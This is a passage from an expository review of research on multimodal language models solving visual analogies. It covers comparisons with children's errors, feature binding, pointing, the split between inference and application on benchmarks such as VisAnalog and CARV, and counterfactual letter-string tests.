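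They then compared models with children in three ways, asking whether the same tasks were hard for both, whether the same questions within a task were hard for both, and whether both chose the same wrong answers. For the last comparison, they ran each model at least ten times per question, shuffling the options, and compared its distribution of answers with that of children of similar ability. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the options of d × ln(d/m), where d is the share of children who chose an option and m is the share of runs in which the model chose it.

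Suppose half the children get a four-option question right, 30% choose a lookalike, and 10% choose each of the other two options. A model that answers in the same proportions has a divergence of zero. If it is right half the time but chooses the lookalike 10% of the time and another wrong option 30% of the time, the divergence is 0.22, even though its score is identical to the children's. A model that is always right has a much higher divergence, about 12.6, because it never makes the children's errors. The formula would divide by zero in this case, so Tan and colleagues add a tiny constant to each share. A large divergence can therefore mean that a model is better than the children, which is one reason to compare a model only with children of a given ability.

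Larger models tended to find the same tasks hard as children did, but even the commercial ones, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, matched the children less closely than one half of the children matched the other. The models did well on vocabulary but were all near chance on mental rotation. Within a task, the difficulty of individual questions for models and for children was usually positively but weakly correlated. Children were relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at fractions. In maths and sentence understanding, small models made errors like those of less able children, and large models' errors were closer to those of more able children. On these tasks it makes some sense to say that a model performs like a younger or an older child.

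Matrix reasoning did not show this pattern. With four options per problem, chance was 25%, and even the best models struggled. How closely a model's errors matched the children's depended on the model. For most models, the match hardly changed with the children's ability, though Tan and colleagues found some exceptions, including the largest models. A small model's mistakes on matrices were therefore not generally those of a weaker child.

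The wording of the prompt also strongly affected the matrix scores. In a preliminary study, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL rose from 44.3% to 57.0% when the prompt had a clearer layout and told the model that it was an expert. Telling the 2-billion-parameter version that it was an expert lowered its score from 38.0% to 17.7%, below chance. The main study used one plain prompt for nearly all the models, which treats them equally but may understate how well each can perform. The children, in contrast, answered a version of the task that researchers had designed and tested for children.

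## Whether models see the objects they must compare

A model may misread the pictures in an analogy by assigning the right features to the wrong objects, so that a red square and a green circle become a green square and a red circle. Keeping track of which features belong to which object is called binding. Some researchers think that poor binding explains many failures on visual analogies, and that the models may reason better than their scores suggest.

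### Why models mix up objects that share features

Suppose a system represents a picture with one unit for each colour and one for each shape. A picture of a red square and a green circle activates the units for red, green, square and circle. A picture of a green square and a red circle activates the same four, so the system can't tell the two pictures apart. A separate unit for every combination would solve this, but eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 units instead of 16, and what the system learned about red squares would not carry over to red circles.

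The system can also keep the shared units and process one object at a time, registering red and square together, then green and circle. According to the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, people do this by attending to one location after another. When they can't, they sometimes combine features from different objects, an error called an illusory conjunction. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models may make the same errors because they process all the patches of an image in parallel.

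Models have more trouble picking out an object when it shares features with the objects around it. In a search for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, for example, every other letter has either the target's shape or its color. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave this task to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Ultra 1.5, all long superseded. The models were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, they made no mistakes, even with 50 other shapes.

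The same models counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They also counted better when the objects differed in colour and shape. When they had to describe a whole scene, they made more errors if it contained more groups of objects that shared colours or shapes. For example, given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model might wrongly report a yellow X.

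These results support an argument about analogies:

1. A visual analogy puts several objects in view, often with colours or shapes in common.
2. Models mix up the features of such objects.
3. A solver with the wrong features will infer the wrong relation, even if it reasons correctly from them.

A model may get a visual analogy wrong because it binds features to objects poorly, rather than because it reasons poorly. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to make the objects easier to see without changing the analogy, and check whether scores rise.

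### One image or three

Campbell and colleagues tested models on 200 simple analogies. Each has a source pair of coloured shapes and two target pairs, and the solver picks the target pair with the same relations as the source. If the source is a red square and a green square, the relations are "same shape" and "different colour", so a blue circle and a yellow circle would be right and two blue circles would be wrong. The models saw either all three pairs in one image or each pair in a separate image.

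The researchers also asked the models to list the features of all the objects and to name the relations within pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one image and with three.

| Model | Features, one image | Features, three | Relations, one image | Relations, three | Analogy, one image | Analogy, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85 | 100 | 80 | 91 | 91 | 99 |
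| GPT-4o | 97 | 100 | 88 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 89 | 56 | 60 |

GPT-4V's results fit the argument well. With one image, it misread some objects and missed 9% of the analogies, but with three it made almost no errors of either kind. However, separate images also show the model which objects form a pair, so better binding may not be the only reason for the improvement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost no errors on the analogies, so there was little to explain.

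Gemini, by contrast, listed every feature correctly, even with one image, but scored 60% on the analogies, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If it identified each pair's relations correctly 89% of the time, independently, it would have all three pairs right on about 70% of the problems, and guessing on the rest would bring its score to about 85%. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from comparing the relations, or from not understanding the task, rather than from confusing the objects.

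The three models that did well on the analogies scored lower on naming the relations. This is possible because the wrong pair matches the source on one of the two relations, so a solver who notices only the other can still choose correctly.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models' poor performance on visual analogies may result from a wider difficulty with scenes that contain many objects. Their results support this for one of the four models. Showing the images separately also helped GPT-4o on VOILA, and o1 on only some KiVA problems.

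### How much binding a vision model holds

When a model confuses two objects, its vision encoder may have lost the information about which features go together, or the language model may have failed to use it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, developed a way to measure what the encoder retains. They define binding information as

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

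Here O is the list of objects in the scene, Z is the encoder's representation of it, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a scene is equally likely to be a red square with a green circle or a green square with a red circle, H(O) is one bit. A representation that records only which colours and shapes are present leaves H(O | Z) at one bit too, so it holds no binding information.

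The researchers' main test used pictures of 18 objects in up to six colours and six shapes, drawn from a larger set of eight of each. The test pictures had an uncertainty of 39.9 bits, or about a trillion possible scenes. The researchers passed the pictures through a vision encoder, DINOv2-Large, and trained small networks, called probes, to read the list of objects from its output.

Like many encoders, DINOv2 produces one token that summarises the whole image and one for each patch. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, of the binding information from the summary token. It was much better at reading which colours and shapes were present, so the summary kept the features but lost many of the pairings. A probe recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%, from the full set of patch tokens. The remaining uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about nine scenes, compared with more than a million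 for the summary token.

In tests that used the summary token and an average of the patch tokens, encoders retained a smaller share of the binding information as the number of colours and shapes grew. DINOv2's share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% when objects hid more of one another. Another encoder, CLIP, retained 47.7% at a resolution of 224 pixels and 56.4% at 336.

Multimodal language models usually receive the patch tokens, so most of the binding information probably reaches them. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) proposes that the encoder holds enough information but the language model fails to decode it. Similarly, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes earlier work in which CLIP's representations contained binding information that was lost when CLIP matched pictures to text.

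Huang and colleagues caution that a probe shows what can be read from a representation, which may be more than the model uses. Their best probe also had the advantage of learning to pick out the relevant patches for each queried object, and it nearly always chose the patch where the object was. A language model would have to do something similar to recover the same information.

### Pointing at one object at a time

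One way to help a multimodal language model see the objects it must compare is to train it to point to them. Before answering, the model writes each object's coordinates, followed by its shape and colour, one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this helps.

Researchers first looked for the cause of the errors in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. Its representations of coloured letters were more similar when the letters shared a colour or a shape, as expected of a system with shared units. When a model produces a word, it gives each image token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token contributes. When Qwen searched for a target, it gave more attention to letters that shared a feature with the target than to the other wrong letters.

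They then examined the attention patterns of Molmo, an open model whose developers had trained it to point. As Molmo wrote each object's coordinates, it attended to that object. To test whether this attention caused the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, which made Molmo more likely to write the other object's coordinates. If the other object came later in the sequence, Molmo continued from there and skipped the ones in between. A small set of components in one layer controlled this, and the researchers found similar components in Qwen. Disabling a few of those greatly reduced Qwen's performance, while disabling others at random did not.

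Pointing improves binding because writing a position directs the model's attention to a single object, so the shape and colour it writes next come from the same place. In the picture of the red square and the green circle, the model writes "red" and "square" before it moves on to the circle.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen on two tasks, with some copies answering directly and others pointing first. In the search task, each training picture with a target had exactly one among 50 objects. Both kinds of model learned this almost perfectly, but only the pointing model still did well on pictures with up to 50 targets, which should be easier. In the counting task, the models trained on pictures of up to ten objects and were tested on pictures of 11 to 15. The direct model dropped to 0%, while the pointing model continued to count well. The direct model had apparently learned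 a shortcut that worked only for pictures like those it had trained on.

The coordinates matter more than the extra writing. Models that wrote dots in place of the coordinates did worse, and so did models that described each object before giving its position.

The researchers describe pointing as a way to eliminate binding errors, but this claim goes beyond what they tested. On photographs, both kinds of model struggled even with the numbers of objects they had trained on, although the pointing model did better on larger numbers. Training also required worked examples for each task, and producing these for every kind of picture would be impractical. The tests show that a model can learn to keep objects apart, but none involved analogies, so they don't show that this would improve its analogies.

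### Binding in newer models

Newer models have solved the simpler search tasks. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50%, the same as guessing, and o4-mini scored 54%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%, about the same as people.

GPT-5.5 seems to have searched the letters roughly one after another. When the target was present, it wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each additional letter, but when colour alone was enough to answer, it wrote no more for larger displays. People also take longer as the number of letters increases. Claude Opus 4.8 did just as well while typically writing only about five tokens in total, so a model doesn't need to write out a search to bind features correctly.

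Crowded photographs are still difficult for models. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked models and people about details of one object in scenes with an average of 48 others of the same kind, such as one bottle on shelves full of bottles. On real photographs, GPT-5 scored 52.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5% and people 89.3%. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question would score 34.3%.

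Binding explains only part of this gap, because the solver also has to work out from a long description which object the question is about. Marking the object in the picture raised scores by about 15.5 points on average. Cropping the picture around the object raised the average of 13 open models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%, still far below their usual scores on other picture tests. A typical analogy problem has fewer than ten pictures and no long descriptions, so binding should be a much smaller obstacle there.

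### Failures that remain when the picture is right

If poor perception were the only problem, a model given a correct description of the picture would solve the analogy. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came close to claiming that perception is the only problem. In its experiments, a model described each picture in a puzzle separately, so that it could not compare pictures at that stage, and then solved the puzzle with the descriptions added. The puzzles came from a small version of ARC, a set of computer-generated Bongard problems and ACRE, another set of abstract puzzles.

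Models did much better with the descriptions. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model by itself. Based on the models' written reasoning, Wang and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about scenes instead of analogies, similarly attributes 66% of failures on images across 24 models to perception.

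The 80% figure probably overestimates the share of failures that better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only a failure of perception.

The gain from descriptions may not come only from better perception. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) gave models maths problems as text and as pictures of the same text. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL solved 75.5% from text and 70.9% from pictures. When it first copied out the text from the picture and then worked from its copy, it solved 76.4%. Of its 144 wrong answers in one run on the pictures, 133 were on problems it could copy correctly. So the model could read and solve such problems, but it reasoned less well when they arrived as images. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had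 a similar gap on graduate-level science questions, scoring 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images. These tasks are not analogies, but a description could help a model with an analogy in the same way, even if the model already saw every object correctly.

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a set of 1,391 visual puzzles. For 209 of them, made from pictures of real objects, the models had to describe the puzzle before solving it. GPT-5.2 then judged each description's accuracy against one that people had checked. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

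| Model | Puzzles solved | Descriptions correct | Solved, description correct | Solved, description wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 27 | 12 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52 | 62 | 69 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 92 | 91 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 86 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 85 | 88 | 88 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, still failed to solve 9% and 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that describing a puzzle accurately is not enough to solve it.

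That is true, but the last column makes it hard to say what went wrong. GPT-4o nearly always failed when its description was wrong, as expected if it relied on what it had written. The two newer models did equally well whether their descriptions were right or wrong, so the descriptions are apparently a poor record of what these models saw. A model could also describe a puzzle correctly and still misread a detail when solving it. The judge disagreed with human graders on 6% of Claude's descriptions (about 13 puzzles) and 8% of GPT-5.6's (about 17). It had passed the descriptions for only 16 of Claude's wrong answers and 21 of GPT-5.6's, so some of those descriptions may have been wrong too.

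A better test is to give the model a description that people have already checked. Given these descriptions, GPT-4o improved by only two to six points and still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles, depending on the type. The smaller models improved more, with LLaVA gaining 42 points on sequence-completion puzzles, but they still made many errors. People solved 98% of a sample of the real-object puzzles from pictures alone, so flawed puzzles don't explain the errors. These older models, then, make some reasoning errors even when they have the right information.

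Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not run this test on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also be harder to run on puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes, which the researchers left out of the 209 because a full description in words might give away the answer. On matrices made of abstract shapes, which were also not among the 209, Claude Opus 5 scored 46%, GPT-5.6 Sol 80% and people 88%. Claude scored 86% on matrices made of real objects. The two sets contain different problems, but a gap that large suggests that Claude had more trouble with the abstract shapes than with the reasoning that matrices require.

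## Finding the relation and applying it

Researchers can measure how many of a model's errors come from misreading a picture by giving the model a correct description of it. They can test a reasoning step in the same way, by supplying its correct result and measuring how much the score rises. In the cup problem, they could tell the solver that the change is "one more" and ask only what should happen to the blue shoe. If the solver usually fails without this hint and succeeds with it, the obstacle was inferring the relation. If the hint makes no difference, the obstacle is applying the rule, or something both versions require, such as recognising the shoe.

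The rise in score only roughly measures a step's difficulty. If a solver finds the relation in 60% of problems and correctly applies a known relation in 70%, and the two are independent, it solves 42% of problems alone and 70% when given the relation. Inference then seems to account for 28 of the lost points and application for the other 30, although the solver fails at inference more often. This happens because finding the relation doesn't help on problems where the solver then applies it wrongly. A factorial design, which supplies the result of each step alone and in combination, shows how much the order of supplying them matters. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) uses such a design and locates the bottleneck in information about the individual instance.

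### Edited photographs

In *VisAnalog*, each problem has the form "A is to B as C is to D". A program applies the same edits to two photographs, A and C, to produce B and D. The model sees only A, B and C, and answers a four-option multiple-choice question about D. One question is about the large text on an aircraft's fuselage, and the options describe its colour, orientation and position.

The five kinds of edit are zooming in on the centre, swapping two quarters of the picture, rotating it, flipping it, and shifting its colours. Each problem uses one to four of them, always in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, with wrong options that describe what D would look like if the solver missed an edit or got the order wrong. Annotators removed problems in which more than one set of edits could turn A into B or more than one option was correct. The researchers also dropped questions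 that neither of two open models could answer when shown D, which left 617.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of edits. The scores are consistent with 226, 159, 157 and 75 questions for one, two, three and four edits, or 617 in total.

| Solver | One edit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| o3 | 77.4 | 66.0 | 49.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 29.3 |
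| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 59.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.8 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 58.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 51.3 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With four edits, every model except Qwen2.5-VL scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL got 39 of the 75 questions right, which is too many to be luck.

The human score is the joint score of two annotators on 40 questions, ten at each level. A pair with a true accuracy of only 70% could plausibly get ten out of ten, so the sample is too small to show that people beat o3 on questions with one edit. It is enough to show that people can find the answers and that they are far ahead on questions with four edits. The annotators knew which edits were possible, but this gave them no advantage because the models' prompt listed the same edits.

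The researchers also checked that models couldn't answer from C alone. They asked the same questions but showed C in place of D, and the models scored at or below chance. Scores below chance make sense because a wrong option that leaves out an edit can be a good description of C. When the researchers showed D itself, the models scored high, often above 80%.

The control doesn't show how a model would do with no picture at all. Gemini wrote many of the wrong options by changing part of the right outcome, much as the program behind the original RAVEN matrices did, so a model might still find the answer by choosing the option with the most common features. This could perhaps explain Qwen2.5-VL's 52%.

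### The inference gap and the application gap

To separate the steps, the researchers gave the model C and T, the exact list of edits, and asked the same question about D. They then defined two gaps, where Acc is the accuracy when the model gets whatever is in the brackets:

inference gap = Acc(C, T) − Acc(A, B, C)

application gap = Acc(D) − Acc(C, T)

The inference gap is how much the model improves when it doesn't have to work out the edits. The application gap is how much it improves when it sees the result instead of having to imagine it. The table shows the calculation for InternVL3.5, in per cent and percentage points.

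| What the model gets | One edit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 51.3 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| C and the list of edits | 70.8 | 70.4 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| D itself | 80.5 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Inference gap | 19.5 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 |
| Application gap | 9.7 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 26.7 |

With two edits, the inference gap is 38.4 points (70.4 − 32.1, subtracted before rounding) and the application gap is 8.8 points (79.2 − 70.4). With four edits, the model got 20 of the 75 questions right from the three pictures, 40 with the list of edits, and 60 when shown D, so each gap is 20 questions, or 26.7 points.

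With four edits, the equal gaps understate how hard it was to find the edits. The score from the three pictures was already at chance, so the inference gap could not have been much larger than 28 points. After the correction for guessing, InternVL3.5 knew the answer to 73% of these questions when it saw D, 38% when it had the list, and 2% when it had to work out the edits. Having to imagine the edits therefore lost it about half of the questions it knew when it saw D, and having to find them lost it nearly all the rest. With two edits, the figures are 72%, 61% and 9%.

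These corrected figures are rough, because the correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options, whereas the wrong options are designed to attract it. But they support the researchers' conclusion that inference was the main bottleneck, and they show that application became much harder as the number of edits grew. Qwen3-VL 8B had the same pattern, with an inference gap of 34.0 and an application gap of 0.6 for two edits, and respective gaps of 21.3 and 17.3 for four. The researchers did not run this test on o3 or the Gemini models, so it does not show where those models failed.

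The inference gap also includes some perception errors. A model given the list of edits doesn't have to look at A and B, and handling one picture instead of three should reduce binding errors. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), which tests how models learn a visual concept from a few examples, makes a cleaner comparison. Two of its conditions give the model the correct image features as text, and one of them also gives it the rule. The difference between the two scores shows how much worse the model does when it has to infer the rule, with no perception errors involved.

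### Combining two sets of changes

Each problem in *CARV* gives two before-and-after pairs of pictures, and the solver must combine the changes from both. Every picture shows one or two of the same everyday item with a piece of furniture. The pictures vary in five properties: the item, the number of items, the type of furniture (table or chair), the furniture's colour (wood, red or blue), and the item's position (on, under, left or right).

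Formally, an image I is a set of properties p with their values v. The change from I to I′ is the set of properties whose values differ:

T(I, I′) = {(p, v → v′) : v ≠ v′}

The changes from the query image I_q to the answer I_a are a combination of the changes in the two pairs:

T(I_q, I_a) = T(I₁, I₁′) O T(I₂, I₂′), where O is ∪ (union), ∩ (intersection) or ∖ (difference)

Suppose that in the first pair, one bottle on a wooden table becomes two bottles on a red table. In the second, one bottle on a wooden table becomes two bottles under a wooden table. The changes are then

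T₁ = {number: one → two, colour: wood → red}

T₂ = {number: one → two, position: on → under}

If the query image is also one bottle on a wooden table, the answers are:

| Operation | Changes to apply | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Union | number, colour, position | two bottles under a red table |
| Intersection | number | two bottles on a wooden table |
| Difference (T₁ ∖ T₂) | colour | one bottle on a red table |

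In this example, both pairs start from the query image. In the harder version, the two pairs and the query all start from different images, so the solver can't just edit one familiar picture. The model writes a caption for the answer, and GPT-4o checks it against the correct one. Its judgments matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage correct and the scores for ordinary single-pair analogies.

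| Model | One pair | Union, same start | Intersection, same start | Difference, same start | Union, different | Intersection, different | Difference, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 73.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 51.6 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 21.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst score was 40.4%, the figure the researchers emphasise. GPT-5.1 got 51.0% on the same problems. Over the six combined conditions, GPT-5.1 averaged 64% and Gemini 56%. Different starting images made unions much harder but had little consistent effect on intersections and differences.

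Some of the drop from one pair to two may come from misreading individual pairs rather than from difficulty combining them. A solver that reads each pair correctly 81.2% of the time, independently, will read both correctly 66% of the time, and GPT-5.1 scored 64.6% on unions with the same starting image. The same calculation gives 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 51.6%, so misreading individual pairs doesn't seem to explain all of its drop.

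All three human participants answered every problem correctly. They came from different backgrounds and had the same short instructions as the models, so this is good evidence that the problems are clear, but not of how often a typical person would make a mistake.

### Which step fails first

The researchers then had the models work through four steps: describe the pictures and what changed (perception), break each change down by property (decomposition), combine the two sets of changes (composition), and apply the result to the query (application). GPT-5.1 compared each step with the correct one and recorded the first error. This was usually in decomposition for the commercial models and in perception for the open models. Few failures started at composition or application. As the number of changes in each pair rose from two to four, a larger share of failures started at decomposition.

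Like Wang and colleagues' count of perception failures, this count is biased towards the early steps because it records only the first failure. GPT-5.1's judgements also matched human labels on only 82% of a sample of 120.

The definition of a decomposition failure was also strict. The model had to write each change as a general property going from one value to another, such as "object position changes from on to under". One model wrote that the toilet paper moves from the floor to the top of the chair. The researchers counted this as a failure because it named the toilet paper instead of the general property, although a person could easily describe the change that way and still solve the problem.

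A test on 100 union problems measured how much the format mattered. One version kept the strict format, another let the model describe the changes in its own words, and a third gave it the correct list of changes.

| Model | Strict format | Own words | Correct changes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 51 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 78 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 90 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 86 | 97 |

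All four models did well once they were given the changes (last column), which is the best evidence that combining and applying them was not the main problem. The researchers' conclusion that the format has only a slight effect doesn't fit GPT-5.1. Compared with the strict format, its score rose 18 points when it could use its own words and 34 when it was given the changes, so more than half of the apparent decomposition problem came from the format. Calculated from the models' own words, as in *VisAnalog*, the inference gap is 16 points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining and applying the changes can account for at most another six and three points, respectively.

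The prompt also mattered a lot for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 86% on these 100 problems with the step-by-step prompt but 51.6% and 40.4% on the full sets of union problems with the short prompt. The step-by-step prompt defines terms (for example, "under" means directly below the furniture, not diagonally) and gives a rule for a property that changes in only one pair. The 100 problems may have been easier than average, but Gemini may also have been able to solve union problems without working through them carefully when given the short prompt.

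### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies came to the opposite conclusion. On KiVA, Yiu and colleagues found that models were better at saying what had changed than at picking the matching pair. On VOILA, Yilmaz and colleagues found that GPT-4o could identify nearly every relation from correct descriptions, but worked out the fourth picture only 17% of the time when it had the relations. On *CARV*, however, GPT-4o scored 86% when it had the correct changes.

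Both tests gave GPT-4o the relation and asked it to describe the resulting picture, so a difference in models can't explain the gap between 17% and 86%. The tests differ in what applying the relation requires. In *CARV*, a change such as "one → two" includes the new value, and the query starts from the old value, so the solver only has to replace the old value with the new one. In VOILA, the solver may have to add two to a different starting number, and it also has to follow the test's convention of answering "any" for irrelevant changes.

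| Test | The relation | How the solver reports it | What applying it involves | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiVA | one change to an object | picks it from a list | picking one of three before-and-after pairs | GPT-4V, o1, LLaVA-1.5, MANTIS |
| VOILA | changes in number, subject and action | in its own words | giving all three properties of the fourth picture | GPT-4o and open models from 2024 |
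| *VisAnalog* | one to four edits | doesn't report it | answering a question about an unseen photograph | two open models, for the gaps |
| *CARV* | two to four changes in each of two pairs | as a list of single changes | describing the answer picture | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and open models |

The relation is also much easier to find in KiVA than in the later tests. A solver that sees one car become two can pick "one more" from a short list. In *VisAnalog*, the solver has to work out a sequence of one to four edits without a list of candidates. If any two quarters of the picture can change places, there are 563 possible sequences, though some have the same effect. Missing a single edit will often make the answer wrong.

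KiVA's scoring makes the early steps look even easier. Yiu and colleagues asked how an object had changed only if the solver had already said correctly what changed. The scores for "how" leave out the problems that the solver understood least, but the scores for picking the match include them. For every type of change, o1 picked the right match more often when it had described the change correctly, so some of its wrong matches probably began with errors in the earlier steps. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better after a correct description, but they were guessing at the match anyway.

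Multiple-choice questions can also hide a model's failure to find the relation. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested GPT-6-Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, on computer-generated Bongard problems. The model picked the right rule from a list 68.8% of the time but stated it correctly in words only 21.3% of the time. Studies will therefore tend to find models good at inference if they offer a list of rules and poor at it if they ask for the rule in words.

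There is independent evidence that applying a relation can be hard even without pictures. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that when language models proposed rules from examples, the answers were often right if a program carried out the rules. Accuracy fell when the models applied their own rules, in one task from more than 80% to almost zero. Those models are now old, but *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) also reports that language models often fail to apply a relation to new entities, sometimes even when they have identified it.

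The clearest experiment with pictures keeps the rule the same and changes only the format of the new case. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) had models write down the rule of an ARC puzzle from its examples and then apply it, with the grids given as text or as images at each stage. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Rule from text, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to images |
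|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Images helped the models slightly in finding the rule but made them much worse at applying it. The last two columns use the same rules, so the 20.5-point drop for o4-mini comes entirely from the application stage. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to imprecise handling of single cells, since a model given a 20 by 20 grid as an image often confuses a cell with its neighbours. An ARC solver has to get every cell right, whereas a *CARV* solver has to produce only a short caption. The difficulty with fine visual detail also fits KiVA, where applying the rule means telling apart three new pictures that may differ only in the direction of a rotation.

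The results are compatible because finding the relation is harder when many relations are possible or several changes happen at once, and applying it is harder when the answer has to be exact or requires many steps. Newer models have also improved at applying simple changes. In the 2026 tests by Das and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at picking the matching KiVA pair than at describing the change.

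More recent models can still fail when a task requires many steps. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn rules and procedures from material that includes images and then apply them to a new case. On a subset of its tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%, and 62.5% when it was given the correct colours, positions and other visual details as text. Some of the remaining failures were errors in carrying out long chains of steps. InternVL3.5 also did worse with more steps on the edited photographs, where its application gap was under ten points for one or two edits and nearly 27 for four.

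## Whether success survives changes that leave the relation intact

Longer chains of steps make a relation harder to apply, so a model can fail on them even if it understands the relation. Researchers can also keep the relation the same and change something that shouldn't matter. In the cup problem, replacing the blue shoe with a green spoon shouldn't trouble a solver that has understood the change from one cup to two. Many language models have failed tests of this kind, and some researchers draw a strong conclusion:

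1. A solver that has grasped a relation still succeeds when only irrelevant details change.
2. Language models often fail when only irrelevant details change.
3. So these models have not grasped the relation.

Researchers often call the altered problems counterfactual tasks, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of its examples is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 5 makes 11. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did better than chance on most altered tasks, but worse than on the usual versions. This drop supports only the conclusion that the models relied to some extent on procedures that work only in familiar conditions.

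Performance may also drop because the change makes the problem harder in a way unrelated to the relation. People, who presumably grasp simple relations, may then do worse too.

### The letter-string dispute

The debate about analogies began with problems without pictures. In a letter-string analogy, for example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates problems with six kinds of change: replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the one before it, extending the sequence, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter and sorting the letters. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy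 had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training.

Letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 may have learned how to solve them from its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore shuffled the alphabet and changed the size of the step from one letter to two. Here is one of their problems:

- Alphabet (first 19 letters): x y l k w b f z t n j r, followed by q a h v g m u
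- Example: q a h v changes to q a h m
- New string: k w b f changes to what?

The first three letters of the example stay the same, and v becomes m. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v (v, g, m). The new string ends in f, and t comes two places after f (f, z, t), so the answer is k w b t. A solver that copied the m would answer k w b m. A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would find that m comes nine places before v, but no letter comes nine places before f.

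GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, while the scores of 121 students stayed high. It did about as well as before only on removing repeated letters and sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem. Hodel and West also checked whether GPT-3 could handle the shuffled alphabet with one-letter steps. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original score on five types, but that allows for a fall of up to 70%, so the check doesn't show that the new alphabet was easy to use.

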